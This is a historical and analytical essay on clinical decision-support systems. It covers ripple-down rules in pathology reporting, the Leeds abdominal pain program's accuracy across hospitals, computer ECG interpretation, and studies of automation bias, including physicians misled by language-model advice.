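The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, which ran in the chemical pathology department at St Vincent's from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the ripple-down method, puts the laboratory's output at about 500 reports a day, of which PEIRS supplied comments for about 100. Before PEIRS, the laboratory's automatic comments were generic and were triggered by a result outside the normal range. For anything more specific, a pathologist had to pick a comment from a list or write one. PEIRS could use a patient's last five sets of results, and a pathologist checked each comment it produced.

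A registrar in chemical pathology, a doctor training to be a specialist, built the knowledge base. It had about 200 rules before PEIRS went into routine use and eventually about 2,000, so the registrar added some 1,800 rules in four years, or nearly two every working day. This was no faster than the GARVAN-ES1 team had managed, but the registrar did it without a knowledge engineer, the specialist who would normally interview experts and turn their answers into rules. The project still needed a researcher to program the underlying software.

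PEIRS stopped because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to a program like PEIRS or receive its interpretations. Nothing in this account suggests that the rules had become outdated or that the pathologists were dissatisfied.

At ten rules an hour, writing 2,000 rules would take about 200 hours. PEIRS had a knowledge base of that size that was easy to maintain, but it became useless to the hospital without a connection to hospital data. Unlike MYCIN and QMR, PEIRS had started with that connection, but it depended on a system that other people could replace. HELP was less vulnerable to this because its rules ran inside the hospital's own information system.

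### The commercial successor

Members of the PEIRS group and some associates founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method. The company's software, first called LabWizard and later RippleDown, can attach several independent comments to one report. PEIRS could reach only one conclusion per case, so a patient with two unrelated abnormalities needed a rule for the combination.

By 2000, a laboratory in Perth that processed more than 3,500 samples a day had been using the software for about 18 months. *Promise versus practice of expert systems* (Skjei, 2000) reports the laboratory's experience as told by Glenn Edwards, a pathologist and the company's chief executive. The laboratory's own staff wrote the rules, in areas such as diabetes, fertility and anaemia, and needed the computer department only for backups and routine maintenance.

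The company's later figures are much larger. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives more than 800 knowledge bases at over 90 sites, and about 16,000 rules in the largest, which pathologists had added over several years. It also describes the growth of a 3,000-rule knowledge base over eight years. Its maintainers spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. That makes at most about 98 hours in all:

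28 + (7 × 10) = 98 hours, or about 2 minutes per rule.

This agrees with the median of a minute or two per rule that the company reports elsewhere.

The software also lets a laboratory send out reports that nobody has read. A pathologist tracks how often staff change a particular comment. If they rarely do, the pathologist can release, say, 80% of the reports with that comment automatically, and the software picks the remaining 20% at random for a person to check. In one knowledge base, the laboratory released about 14% of reports this way after 2,000 cases, 40% after 4,000 and 80% after 8,000.

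*Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013) covers about 7.5 million reports that 12 laboratories processed between April and September 2011. The laboratories released 85.4% of them without human review. One laboratory, which used the software to write detailed letters about bone density, reviewed every report. The others released between 48% and 96% automatically.

These percentages partly reflect local policy. Compton cites a study of a different laboratory system in which seven experts reviewed the same 591 blood reports, and each would have released between 75% and 95% of them without a further check. A high rate of automatic release shows that pathologists trust the comments, but it is weaker evidence that the comments are right than checking them directly.

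Staff read 14.6% of the reports and changed 9.7% of those, or about 1.4% of the total. Compton rounds this to 1.5% and concludes that the software gave appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases. That figure counts all 6.4 million unread reports as correct. If staff would have changed the unread reports at the same rate, it would be about 90%.

Two facts suggest that the unread reports are better than that. Pathologists release only the kinds of report that have a good record, and people read the doubtful ones. Many changes were also not corrections, since staff deleted notes meant only for the laboratory and trainees reworded comments that were already accurate. However, staff changed 10.6% of reports in the knowledge bases where they read every report, including the easy ones. Those knowledge bases mostly covered specialized, low-volume areas, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The random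 checks could provide a much better estimate, but Compton does not report their results separately.

In the knowledge base that reached 80% automatic release, the share of reports that staff changed eventually fell to zero, although nobody had added further rules. Compton suggests that the staff had decided their small changes were not worth making. They may also have been reading less carefully, which would look the same in the logs.

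Automatic release matters for upkeep because ripple-down rules improve only when somebody objects to a report. If medical opinion changes, the old rules will keep producing the old comments, and nobody will be checking most of the reports. Researchers in the group worked on this weakness. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a program that warns whenever a case differs from those it has handled before. It would give no warning if the accepted advice changed for a familiar kind of patient.

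### What the upkeep figures leave out

Most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the method. Compton helped invent it and, as a footnote in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* discloses, owns a small share of the company. The company published the 2013 study, and the data came from its customers' logs. The figures shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, since they record what users did over several years and include some awkward results. But outsiders have not had the chance to check them the way specialists from other institutions checked MYCIN's prescriptions.

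The minute or two spent adding each rule covers only selecting the relevant feature on the screen. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains that a pathologist who sets out to add a rule has already seen what is wrong with the report and why. The figure therefore excludes the pathologist's years of training and the time spent reading the report and looking up any evidence.

At Pittsburgh, by contrast, searching the literature was most of the work. The two to four weeks spent on a disease profile come to roughly one to two hours per finding, some sixty times as long as a ripple-down rule took. The Pittsburgh contributors had to establish what the literature said, whereas the pathologist was recording an opinion already formed. GARVAN-ES1's rate of two rules a day is a fairer comparison, because its rules covered the same subject and served the same purpose. But that rate comes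 from maintaining a system in use, while the ripple-down rate comes from rebuilding it.

The hours also exclude the work of connecting the software to the laboratory's computers, which *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* calls a major issue in any installation by the company. After the experience with PEIRS, it would be most useful to know how much work this connection takes.

Laboratory reporting suits the method unusually well. The data arrive in a standard form, the same kinds of case come back every day, and a pathologist has to look at some of the reports anyway, so correcting a rule adds little work. In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), Compton and colleagues used logs to show that pathologists were still adding rules after years of use, and doing so quickly, whatever the size of the knowledge base. But they left open whether experts in other fields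 would choose to do the same.

Ripple-down rules have had some success outside medicine. IBM researchers compared ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses, testing ripple-down rules against two methods that learn from data. All three did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all of India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that the people writing the rules understood what an address should look like, whereas the other methods relied only on statistics from one region.

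Hospital alerts are closer to the other systems in this history, and their rules changed often. In *Evolution of a knowledge base for a clinical decision support system*, Jenders, Huang and colleagues (1998) counted 2,020 distinct versions of 156 rule modules over 78 months at Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York, or about 13 per module. Even if every module had existed for the whole period, each would have averaged a new version about every six months. Some of the changes may have been trivial, but someone still had to make each one without damaging the rest of the knowledge base.

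Some rules need changing for non-medical reasons. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, gave Skjei the example of a doctor who is at the hospital only on certain days and wants to see results only from certain critical care units. If the doctor's schedule changes and nobody updates the rule, important results may stop arriving, and the doctor may not know they are missing. Ripple-down rules would make the correction quick to enter, but they depend on a person seeing a wrong report, and in Friedman's example the doctor receives no report.

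## The Leeds abdominal pain program: results in other hospitals

At the University of Leeds, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in the department of surgery built a program that calculated the most likely cause of a new patient's sudden abdominal pain from a table of how often past patients with each disease had each symptom and sign. The Pittsburgh and Sydney systems, by contrast, stored knowledge that doctors had published or put into words. The Leeds program stands somewhere between written rules and learned systems, because people chose its diseases and questions but its numbers came from patients' records. Many other hospitals tried it, and their results show how well such a system works away from where it was built.

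About half of hospital patients with sudden abdominal pain have non-specific pain, which usually goes away without anyone finding a cause. Many of the rest have appendicitis. The appendix can perforate, or burst, if surgeons wait too long, but operating too readily can lead to a negative laparotomy, in which they open the abdomen and find nothing that needed emergency surgery.

### Turning counts into a diagnosis

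The program used Bayes' formula, as some of HELP's modules did, and applied it to many findings at once. A small version with invented numbers and only two diagnoses shows the method. Of 100 past patients, 30 had appendicitis and 70 had non-specific pain. A new patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, as it did in 60% of the appendicitis patients and 15% of the others. The patient also has rebound tenderness, a pain that comes when the doctor's hand lifts quickly off the abdomen. Doctors had recorded this in 70% of the appendicitis patients and 20% of the others. The program multiplies these figures:

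- appendicitis: 30 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 12.6
- non-specific pain: 70 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 2.1

The probability of appendicitis is 12.6 ÷ (12.6 + 2.1), or about 86%.

This multiplication is correct only if the two findings are unrelated among patients with the same disease. If they tend to occur together, the program counts some of the evidence twice. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) notes that such double counting makes predictions too optimistic. It seems to have had little effect on which diagnosis the program ranked first.

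### The first trial in Leeds

In 1971 de Dombal's group tested the program on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The surgeons did not see its answers while treating these patients. The program's first choice was correct in 279 cases (91.8%), and the most senior doctor to see each patient was correct in 242 (79.6%). It recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. The group counted ten cases as failures because the program could not attempt them. Eight of these patients had diseases that were not on its list, and for the other two the doctors could not agree on the findings.

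That was a strict way to score the program, but the trial conditions also favored it. Its developers ran the trial in their own hospital, and registrars, who were fairly experienced surgeons in training, collected the findings it used.

The doctors improved as well. In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that perforated before surgery had fallen from 36% to 4% during the trial, and that negative laparotomies had also dropped sharply. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures rose back towards their old levels. The program's advice may have helped, but the researchers suggested that doctors also benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of putting a case into a form the computer could use.

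### What changed outside the surgical ward

The program's accuracy fell when it moved to another department of the same hospital. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) reports a test on 1,196 patients at the General Infirmary's emergency department. The program was right in 65% of cases and the doctors in 65.6%.

The invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose only 10 of every 100 patients in the emergency department have appendicitis. For a patient with the same two findings, the products become 4.2 for appendicitis and 2.7 for non-specific pain, and the true probability of appendicitis is 61%. Now suppose doctors there also use "rebound tenderness" more loosely, and record it in 80% of appendicitis patients and 50% of the others. The true probability drops to 42%. A program still using the old table would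 report 86%, with no sign of the error on the printout. Researchers now call this kind of mismatch between old and new patients dataset shift.

The real differences between patient populations were at least as large. Appendicitis accounted for 28% of patients in the 1971 trial but only 6% in a later study at the emergency department of Whipps Cross Hospital in London. In a British sample that Liu and colleagues cite, about a tenth of emergency department patients had urinary or gynaecological problems, which the first version of the program did not cover.

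The Leeds group added those diseases and replaced its original 600 case histories with data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the new version in eight English hospitals. The program was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Doctors had left out some cases they thought obvious, and including these raised the figure to just over 70%.

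Results in other hospitals were worse than in Leeds. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Graham Sutton, 1989) compared two versions of the program with doctors in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original was right in 48–59% of cases, an amended version in 56–62%, and the doctors in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Defenders of the Leeds program objected that the original version in this comparison still lacked gynaecological and urinary diseases. But a slightly modified version also did worse than doctors in rural Norway, where it was right in only 53% of 77 cases, against 65% for the doctors, and could not classify 18% of the patients.

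It is less clear whether a hospital could have restored the program's accuracy by counting its own patients. Local counts would correct both problems in the invented example, the different mix of diseases and the looser use of a term. They would not help with a disease missing from the list, or with a patient who arrives before the telltale signs have developed. Sutton's amended version did somewhat better than the original but was still less accurate than the doctors. With the 13-country data, which were far from local, the program did slightly better in eight hospitals than the earlier version had done in the Leeds emergency department. None of these results isolates the effect of local counts, and none is close to the original 92%. That figure probably depended a good deal on the kind of patient who reached a surgical ward.

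Other decision tools for abdominal pain also lost accuracy away from the places where they were built. Liu and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of such tools, using a measure that combines the share of appendicitis cases a tool detects with the share of other patients it correctly rules out. Tools scored about eight times as high on this measure where they were built as at independent centres. At that ratio, a tool that classified 90% of both groups correctly where it was built would classify about 76% correctly elsewhere. The studies also differed in their patients, dates and tools, so the change of site cannot explain the whole gap. Developers who tested their own tools also reported better results than outsiders did.

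Counts can go out of date even in the hospital that supplied them. In the 1950s, perforated peptic ulcer was second only to appendicitis as a reason for surgery in British patients with abdominal pain, but it has since become much rarer. A table based on those older patients would make perforated ulcers seem too likely today, even though its counts were accurate when they were collected.

### Why the doctors improved

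The 1986 study by Adams and colleagues covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. It compared 4,075 patients seen before the program was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix perforated before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious errors of management | 0.9% | 0.2% |
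| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All these changes except the fall in deaths were statistically significant. But Liu and colleagues did not accept the study as evidence of the program's effect. They point out that the hospitals followed different protocols, so it was in effect eight separate studies. Comparing one period with another also cannot rule out that other changes in the hospitals contributed to the results.

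Some of the improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor gave none fell from 14% to 2%. Before the program arrived, doctors who gave a diagnosis were right about 53% of the time. At that rate, the additional diagnoses would account for roughly 6 of the 20 percentage points gained.

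The program was also only slightly more accurate than the doctors using it, at 68% against 65%, so its advice does not obviously explain such a large improvement. The project had also introduced a structured form that prompted doctors to ask about and record each finding and, in some places, regular feedback on their own results.

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to separate these effects. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and the computer. With forms, computer and feedback together, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In their statistical analysis, the forms and the computer each made a significant contribution, of about equal size. According to Liu and colleagues, Friedman and Wyatt later reanalysed the data and got a very different result. They divided a 27% improvement after six months into 14% from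 the forms, 13% from the feedback and 1% from the computer's advice (the parts add up to 28 because of rounding).

Both results could be right if the advice helped doctors who had no other feedback but added almost nothing for those who did. A doctor who enters a case and sees a different diagnosis on the screen is getting a kind of feedback.

Liu and colleagues found only one study of the program's effects that met their standards, which Wellwood and colleagues published in 1992. They describe it as a trial in which 40 doctors, randomly assigned to four groups, saw 5,193 patients. Doctors without any aid admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital. The figure was 38.2% with forms, 38.5% with forms and the program, and 34.2% with forms, the program and monthly feedback meetings. The program's advice therefore did not reduce admissions beyond the effect of the forms. The groups did not differ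 significantly in perforated appendices or negative laparotomies.

The unaided group in Wellwood's 1992 trial almost certainly consisted of patients seen at Whipps Cross before the program arrived, in which case nobody had randomly assigned their doctors to go without help. Adams and colleagues had listed 1,611 patients at the hospital before the program, of whom 689 were admitted, and 3,583 afterwards, of whom 1,332 were admitted. Wellwood's unaided group had 1,610 patients and 689 admissions, and the other three groups add up to exactly 3,583 and 1,332. The comparison between forms alone and forms with the program may still be sound, but the 1992 results come from the same patients as part of the 1986 study and cannot count as independent confirmation. They are also a weak test of the advice, because doctors had the program's output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of eligible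 cases.

Evidence from other hospitals is mixed on whether the computer itself made a difference. In West Lothian, Scotland, its output came back too late to affect most decisions, yet doctors' accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. The forms and regular review of results must have produced most of that improvement. But when some hospitals kept using the forms while the computer was unavailable, their rates of perforation and negative laparotomy moved back towards the old levels. This is the best evidence that the computer mattered, although those hospitals may also have lost the feedback and some of the doctors' interest along with it.

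The forms and feedback probably produced most of the improvement, and the advice had a smaller effect that these studies cannot measure well. Sutton reached a similar view in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989). The review criticized the trials for poor design and selective reporting but accepted that patients had fared better after the program's introduction, and Sutton wanted future work to concentrate on forms and feedback. De Dombal continued to defend computer support, and in *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* (1990) cited studies of nearly 100,000 patients. But his group was also looking at other ways to help, and *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared live advice with forms and with computer-based teaching.

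### Why few hospitals kept using it

Of the 76 doctors in the 1986 study who answered a survey, 94% wanted the program to be more widely available, though 30% said it took too much time when they were busy. But doctors did not always keep using it. At one of the eight hospitals, they used the computer for 64% of cases at first and eventually for only 10%.

*Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports on seven health districts in north-west England that began trying the program in 1987. After twelve months only two still used it routinely. In interviews, managers, consultants and clerical staff gave three main reasons: consultants did not support it, junior doctors disliked it, and there were too few clerical staff.

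The junior doctors' complaint is easy to understand, because at Whipps Cross the form took three minutes and the computer another five, and the doctor was entering facts already written on paper. Like MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, the program had no connection to the patient's record. Paper was also cheap. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer, but they seem to have divided the price of a handheld computer, £70 to £450, by the 50 pence they allowed for one sheet of paper. At one sheet per patient, a £450 computer would match the cost of paper after 900 patients, excluding software and maintenance.

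Staff cost more than equipment. In the 1986 study, each hospital's computer cost £2,500 to buy and £500 a year to maintain, while a part-time project assistant, where there was one, cost about £3,000 a year. Adams and colleagues expected savings from shorter stays and fewer operations to far exceed these costs. In the hospitals where they encouraged doctors to consult the computer, research assistants entered 40% of the cases it received. The assistants also followed up patients and told doctors whether their diagnoses had been correct, so a hospital that installed the program without an assistant lost much of this feedback as well as help entering cases.

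## Computer-read electrocardiograms: doctors who accept wrong advice

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and most modern ECG machines print an interpretation next to it. Doctors had to type the facts into MYCIN and the Leeds program, but an ECG machine collects its own data, so its advice can be on the page before a doctor has looked at the tracing, whether or not anyone asked for it. GE Healthcare's *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm* cites a medical review's figure of more than 100 million computer readings a year in the United States. The advice can also mislead doctors, and researchers have studied that danger since the 1990s.

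### How a machine reads a tracing

Work on computer interpretation of electrocardiograms began in the early 1960s. In a 1992 thesis, Kors divides the programs into two parts. The measurement part deals with interference, finds the waves in the signal and marks where each one starts and ends. The diagnostic part then applies criteria to the measurements.

A normal heartbeat appears on the tracing as a small bump, called the P wave, followed by a tall spike. The P wave comes from the heart's upper chambers and the spike from the lower ones. In atrial fibrillation the upper chambers quiver, so the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. A rule for it in plain English might read:

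> IF the intervals between heartbeats are irregular, AND there are no visible P waves, THEN print "atrial fibrillation".

In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) knew of no detailed published account of the real criteria, but thought the criteria probably worked much like this. Such a rule can easily give a wrong diagnosis. An extra heartbeat makes the rhythm irregular, and if the program also misses small P waves, it prints "atrial fibrillation" for a patient who does not have it. In one case, a program mistook the movements of a patient's left leg for the waves of atrial flutter, a related disorder.

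Emergency Medicine Cases, a teaching site for emergency doctors, adds that the programs cannot compare a tracing with the patient's earlier ones or take the patient's condition into account. A doctor therefore has to check the reading and correct any errors, which cardiologists call over-reading. After a study of computer errors at NewYork-Presbyterian, Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist there, called this check mandatory.

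Early evidence suggested that a cardiologist would be a useful check on these programs. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on tracings from 1,220 people. Of these people, 382 were controls, and the rest had had a heart attack, had thickened heart muscle, or both. Doctors had established each diagnosis without using the ECG. The median program classified 69.7% of cases correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3%, though the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists. The programs detected 58.8% of heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart, and the cardiologists detected 71.7%.

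*Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* notes that these programs are no longer available. The study was not designed to test the diagnosis of rhythm disorders. It also tested people and programs separately, whereas a doctor in practice usually sees the printed reading along with the tracing, and is often not a cardiologist. EMOttawa (2021), an emergency medicine blog, summarizes a review of 78 studies in which medical students read 42% of ECGs correctly, residents (doctors in specialist training) 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology trainees 75%.

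### Experiments with correct and incorrect readings

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) tested what the printed reading does to a doctor's own. They gave residents in internal medicine two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw the computer's readings for the first set only, and the other group saw them for the second set only, so every tracing had some readers with the computer's help and some without. Two cardiologists decided which computer readings were right. Lindow and colleagues give the share of ECGs that the residents read correctly:

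| | Without computer reading | With computer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computer was right | 53% | 68% |
| Computer was wrong | 57% | 48% |

A correct reading raised doctors' accuracy by 15 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 9. If those effects stayed the same whatever the program's error rate, the program would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 9 ÷ (15 + 9), or about 38%, of the time. Doctors would probably stop trusting a program that was wrong that often, but the calculation shows that average accuracy can rise even when a program causes many new mistakes. A trial that reports only the average is therefore a poor test of safety.

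In an earlier study by Hillson and colleagues, which used simulated cases, computer readings improved primary care doctors' diagnoses and cut their reading time by 25%. The program gave the wrong rhythm for two of the ECGs. Only 24% of the doctors corrected one error, and only 10% corrected the other.

A wrong computer reading can also influence treatment without changing how the doctor interprets the tracing. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, randomly assigned residents to see an ECG with or without an erroneous computer reading. The two groups interpreted the tracing much the same way, yet 30% of those who saw the error recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, against 10% of the others. The trial used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. If the effect is real,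 counting the errors that doctors correct on paper will underestimate the harm.

### False atrial fibrillation in practice

Atrial fibrillation increases the risk of stroke, and doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. A patient treated because of a false diagnosis risks bleeding for no benefit. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reinterpreted 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 of them (19%), from 382 patients.

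For 92 of those 382 patients (24%), the physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the error. According to medical records, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. For 43 patients, the final diagnosis was intermittent atrial fibrillation.

Lindow and colleagues repeated this kind of study in Swedish primary care. They collected every ECG that the program had labeled as atrial fibrillation or flutter in one region over six months, using one per patient. Of 988 readings, 89 (9%) were wrong. The error rate was 34% for flutter and 7% for fibrillation. The doctor's own interpretation was on file for 77 of the 89 patients. In 36 of these cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the error, and 12 patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed on record, and five later received a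 correct diagnosis.

Both studies used past records that doctors had not written for research. Both began with patients for whom the computer had printed a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so they cannot show how often the programs missed the condition. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who read the same tracings without the computer, so the doctors might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

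### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person adopts a wrong answer from the system, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

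*Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, gives an example of the harm an error of omission can do. A patient with untreated atrial fibrillation arrived in hospital with a severe stroke. A pacemaker was keeping the heartbeat regular, which hid the usual sign of the disorder. On an earlier ECG, the computer had reported only the pacemaker, and the physician who checked the reading had agreed.

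A doctor can accept a wrong reading without being biased. In the Swedish study, nine out of ten readings of atrial fibrillation or flutter were right, so a doctor with ordinary skill does well to accept such a reading unless something on the tracing contradicts it, even though the doctor will occasionally be wrong. Lindow and colleagues thought several of the false readings were hard to detect, and that nobody could expect doctors who have to cover so many subjects to know ECGs deeply.

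Automation bias is easier to identify when a doctor records a correct answer before seeing the wrong advice and then abandons it. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with suggestions from a learned system. The suggestions improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts replaced a correct first estimate with an inaccurate suggestion. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6 to 11%.

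People may defer to advice from any source they think is competent. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made the participants less accurate whichever label it carried. A machine differs from a colleague mainly in how often it gives advice and how many doctors see the same mistake.

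### What a signature adds

The Swedish figures allow a rough estimate of how much a doctor's check helps. The program got 9% of the readings wrong and doctors let 47% of those errors through, so about 4% of the readings would still be wrong after the check. The true result could be worse, because the study did not measure how often doctors rejected a correct reading.

The benefit depends heavily on who signs. Primary care doctors asked a cardiologist for help in nine of the Swedish cases, and the cardiologist corrected the error every time. The doctors probably already had doubts in those nine cases, so cardiologists might not have caught the error in all 89. Even so, a signature from a doctor who cannot reliably find P waves adds little information about the rhythm, whatever its legal weight.

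Hospitals also have a practical reason not to make the check too thorough. Computer readings are useful partly because they save time, and a doctor who studies each tracing from the beginning loses that saving. At one extra minute per tracing, 100 million readings a year would take about 1.7 million hours, the full working time of more than 900 doctors. When Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images, the experts relied more on the suggestions and made larger errors, although they did not abandon correct estimates more often.

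Every patient in Sweden who starts an anticoagulant goes to a special service for those drugs. Lindow and colleagues proposed that physicians there with expert knowledge of ECGs read the tracing again. This would concentrate scarce skill on the few patients about to receive a risky treatment, but it would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed.

### Learned models that read heart tracings

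Learned models have begun to read electrocardiograms too. *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, another post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, cites a 2019 comparison of a neural network with a rule-based program on 24,123 tracings. In 38% of the cases where the rule-based program made a mistake, the reading was still wrong after a physician had checked it.

It is hard to say how far learned models have replaced the rules. GE Healthcare mentions artificial intelligence among the recent advances in ECG reading, but its figure of 100 million readings does not separate learned models from rule-based programs. Both give the doctor a short printed conclusion. A more accurate model would produce fewer wrong conclusions, but doctors would still have to recognize the wrong ones, and would have less practice at it.

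### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a paragraph of reasons for its diagnosis, which may make a mistake more persuasive than a two-word printout would. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and offered them advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. Physicians could ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

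The physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop in score on those cases may have been about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so the difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the absence of help from correct advice.

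*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a better comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A system built on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 56.9% of cases if the doctor could see it and in 40.4% if it was hidden.

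Most of the agreement therefore came from cases that misled both the doctors and the system. The remaining difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out either no effect or a large one. Counting every agreement with a wrong suggestion as automation bias would have exaggerated the problem, and the same caution applies to the ECG records from Bogun's patients and from Sweden. The system did help doctors on average, raising the share of consultations in which they listed the correct diagnosis among their top three from 62.3% to 74.6% after statistical adjustment. The researchers had chosen unusually difficult cases, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

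*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, the researchers had simulated the system, and a real product that made so many errors might soon lose its users' trust.

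Evidence from routine care is less clear. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 patient visits at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 visits, and 67 of these appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The model also helped clinicians remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 visits. A trial of a different system, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, detected no difference between the notes of doctors with and without its help. This is some evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but their notes could still contain a few of its wrong conclusions.

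### Training and changes to the display

Training did not remove the effect in Qazi's trial. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the number of errors the physicians accepted.

Explanations have not reliably stopped doctors from accepting wrong advice either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the way a language model presented its answer changed how often doctors followed a wrong diagnosis.

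Citations seem a better safeguard, because a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

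In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease could seem to prove a claim that it did not establish.

These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which wrong answers came with convincing passages. The physicians may also have already been less sure of themselves on those questions. The researchers suggest, without having tested either idea, that a system should warn doctors when its search for evidence was weak and make them complete a specific check before changing an answer.

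### Loss of skill

Doctors can overrule a machine only if they can still do the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether experienced doctors at four centres in Poland lost this ability after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

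That is a drop of about a fifth, in a measure that matters for preventing cancer. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or whether practice without AI would reverse it. Medical Economics nevertheless treats loss of skill among these doctors as an established pattern. It also describes the opposite problem, in which highly trained experts override advice that is more accurate than their own judgement, as doctors often do with automatic drug warnings.

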